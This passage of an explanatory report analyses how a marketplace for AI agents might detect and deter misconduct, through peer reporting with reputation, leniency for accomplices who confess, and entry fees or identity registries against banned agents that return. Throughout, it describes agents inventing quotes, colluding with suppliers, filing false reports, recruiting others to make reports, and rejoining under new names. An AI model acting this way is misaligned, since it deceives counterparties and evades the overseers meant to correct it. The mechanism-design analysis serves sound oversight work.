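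Ye and Steinhardt explain that Backfire treats an honest mistake as harshly as deliberate abuse, and that an honest reporter can also be removed because of the verifier's mistake. If the verifier wrongly rejects 30% of accurate reports, an agent that files five accurate reports has only a 17% chance of staying on the platform. It would do better to keep quiet, and the platform would lose the information it needs.

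EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, which makes it the safer choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect. In eight settings it also used less computing for verification than Checked. However, when the researchers ran EscRepVote in the first setting again with half as many runs, it scored 3.40 instead of 2.76, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

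Ye and Steinhardt also point out that, unlike in the simulations, real agents don't divide neatly into good and bad, and an adversary could try to fool the verifier. Their analysis of reputation doesn't cover groups of agents that coordinate their reports, although a few fine-tuned agents did try to recruit others to report a third party.

### When the verifier cannot see the breach

All the mechanisms except Naive need a verifier that can tell a true report from a false one. In these simulations, most of the evidence was in what the agents wrote or how much they fished, which the verifier could read. The reports helped the verifier find this evidence but added none of their own, apart from the reporter's stated reason. If a reporter invented a quote, the verifier would find nothing in the message to confirm the report.

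The model that judged the final results could read the agents' private reasoning, which a real platform would lack, as well as their actions. The verifier saw only the actions. Even with this advantage, the judging model missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that a stronger model found, so some reports counted as false may have been true.

Reputation can't make up for a verifier that is little better than guessing. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of true reports and 40% of false ones. Under RepVote, an honest reporter's reputation tends towards 0.6 and a liar's towards 0.4. Both values are below 2/3, so eventually neither reporter can trigger a check alone. Under EscRepVote, both reputations tend towards zero. The experiment therefore supports peer reporting only for breaches that a verifier can confirm once somebody points them out.

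Peers could still help detect invented quotes if they supplied facts that the marketplace doesn't have. When the manufacturer's agent says its current supplier charges $1.00, the marketplace could ask that supplier whether this is right and pass on only the answer. This would avoid a regular exchange of prices between suppliers that could help them form a cartel. But the check would depend on the current supplier telling the truth, and it may be tempted to call a genuine quote false to keep the customer.

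### Confessions from accomplices

When a breach needs more than one party, each accomplice already has the evidence. The earlier proposal to accept a rival's quote only if the rival has signed it wouldn't stop the manufacturer from persuading a friendly supplier to sign an offer it doesn't intend to honour. The signature would be valid, and only the two of them would know that the offer was false.

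Competition authorities offer leniency to the first cartel member that confesses. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites a European cartel of truck manufacturers. The European Commission fined its members €2.93 billion in 2016, but MAN, which had revealed the cartel, received full immunity and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Members that cooperated later got smaller reductions, so each had a reason to cooperate early.

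Suppose the manufacturer and the friendly supplier each gain 2 from the false quote, and there is a 10% chance that the marketplace discovers it, cancels their gains and fines each 8. If both stay silent, each has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1. A firm that confesses first gives up its gain but pays no fine, so it gets 0, and its partner gets −8. A firm that expects its partner to stay silent therefore does better by staying silent too, so immunity alone works only if the firms distrust each other.

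A reward for confessing changes this. If it is more than 1, confessing pays better whatever the partner does, so neither firm can rely on the other's silence. But Idowu and colleagues warn that agents could take turns colluding and confessing to collect rewards. Two firms that stage a confession jointly lose money if the marketplace pays the reward only from the fine it has collected from the partner and keeps part of that fine.

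Idowu and colleagues also suggest separate whistleblower agents that do not compete and are rewarded only for detecting collusion. These agents would have no competitors to eliminate, but they might still invent cases to earn the reward.

Their paper proposes these ideas for AI agents without testing them, and it lists several problems. An agent may have learned to collude without representing what it does as collusion, and then it has nothing to confess. Accomplices may also punish an agent that reports them. The platform can make retaliation harder by keeping the reporter's name secret, as in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, but if only two agents colluded, the other one knows who reported it.

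Two copies of the same model may be especially hard to persuade to report each other. If each expects the other to reason the same way, both may stay silent even when there is a reward for confessing, because they get 1 each if both stay silent but would share a fine if both confessed. Leniency also does not help against a manufacturer that invents a quote by itself.

### Banned agents that come back

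Exclusion deters an agent only if the agent can't return under a new name. If the marketplace bans the manufacturer's agent in May and the firm registers another in June, the firm has lost nothing. Idowu and colleagues add that a developer could change a banned model's parameters by 1% and present it as a new model.

A false reporter also regains its influence by taking a new name. An agent with a reputation of 0.13 under EscRepVote would start again at 2/3. Ye and Steinhardt ran simulations in which removed agents never came back, and they left changing populations to future work.

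The researchers Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that when new names are free, a community can deter cheats only by treating all newcomers worse than established members. A cheat then loses something by starting again, but honest newcomers pay the same price. For example, the marketplace could charge an entry fee E. With the alarm from the section on reciprocity (q = 0.2, f = 0.05) and a discount factor of 0.95, a lie gains 2 now and raises the chance of a ban, and so of paying the fee again next month, by 0.15. The fee deters lying if

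0.95 × 0.15 × E ≥ 2,

or if E is at least 14, nearly five months of honest profit. An honest firm would also pay it again after every false alarm, at an average cost of 0.67 a month. A probation in which established firms give each newcomer only the payoff from mutual lying would have to last nine months to have the same effect. Either would discourage small firms from joining, which may suit the established firms very well.

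The alternative is to make names hard to replace. If each agent's ID pointed to the verified firm it acts for, the marketplace could ban the firm instead of the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) proposes a registry that would tie each AI agent to an identified legal person. But a company is a legal person too, and in many countries the owners of a banned one could cheaply set up another. So the marketplace would have to find out who owns each company, or require a deposit large enough that abandoning a company costs more than its lies have earned.
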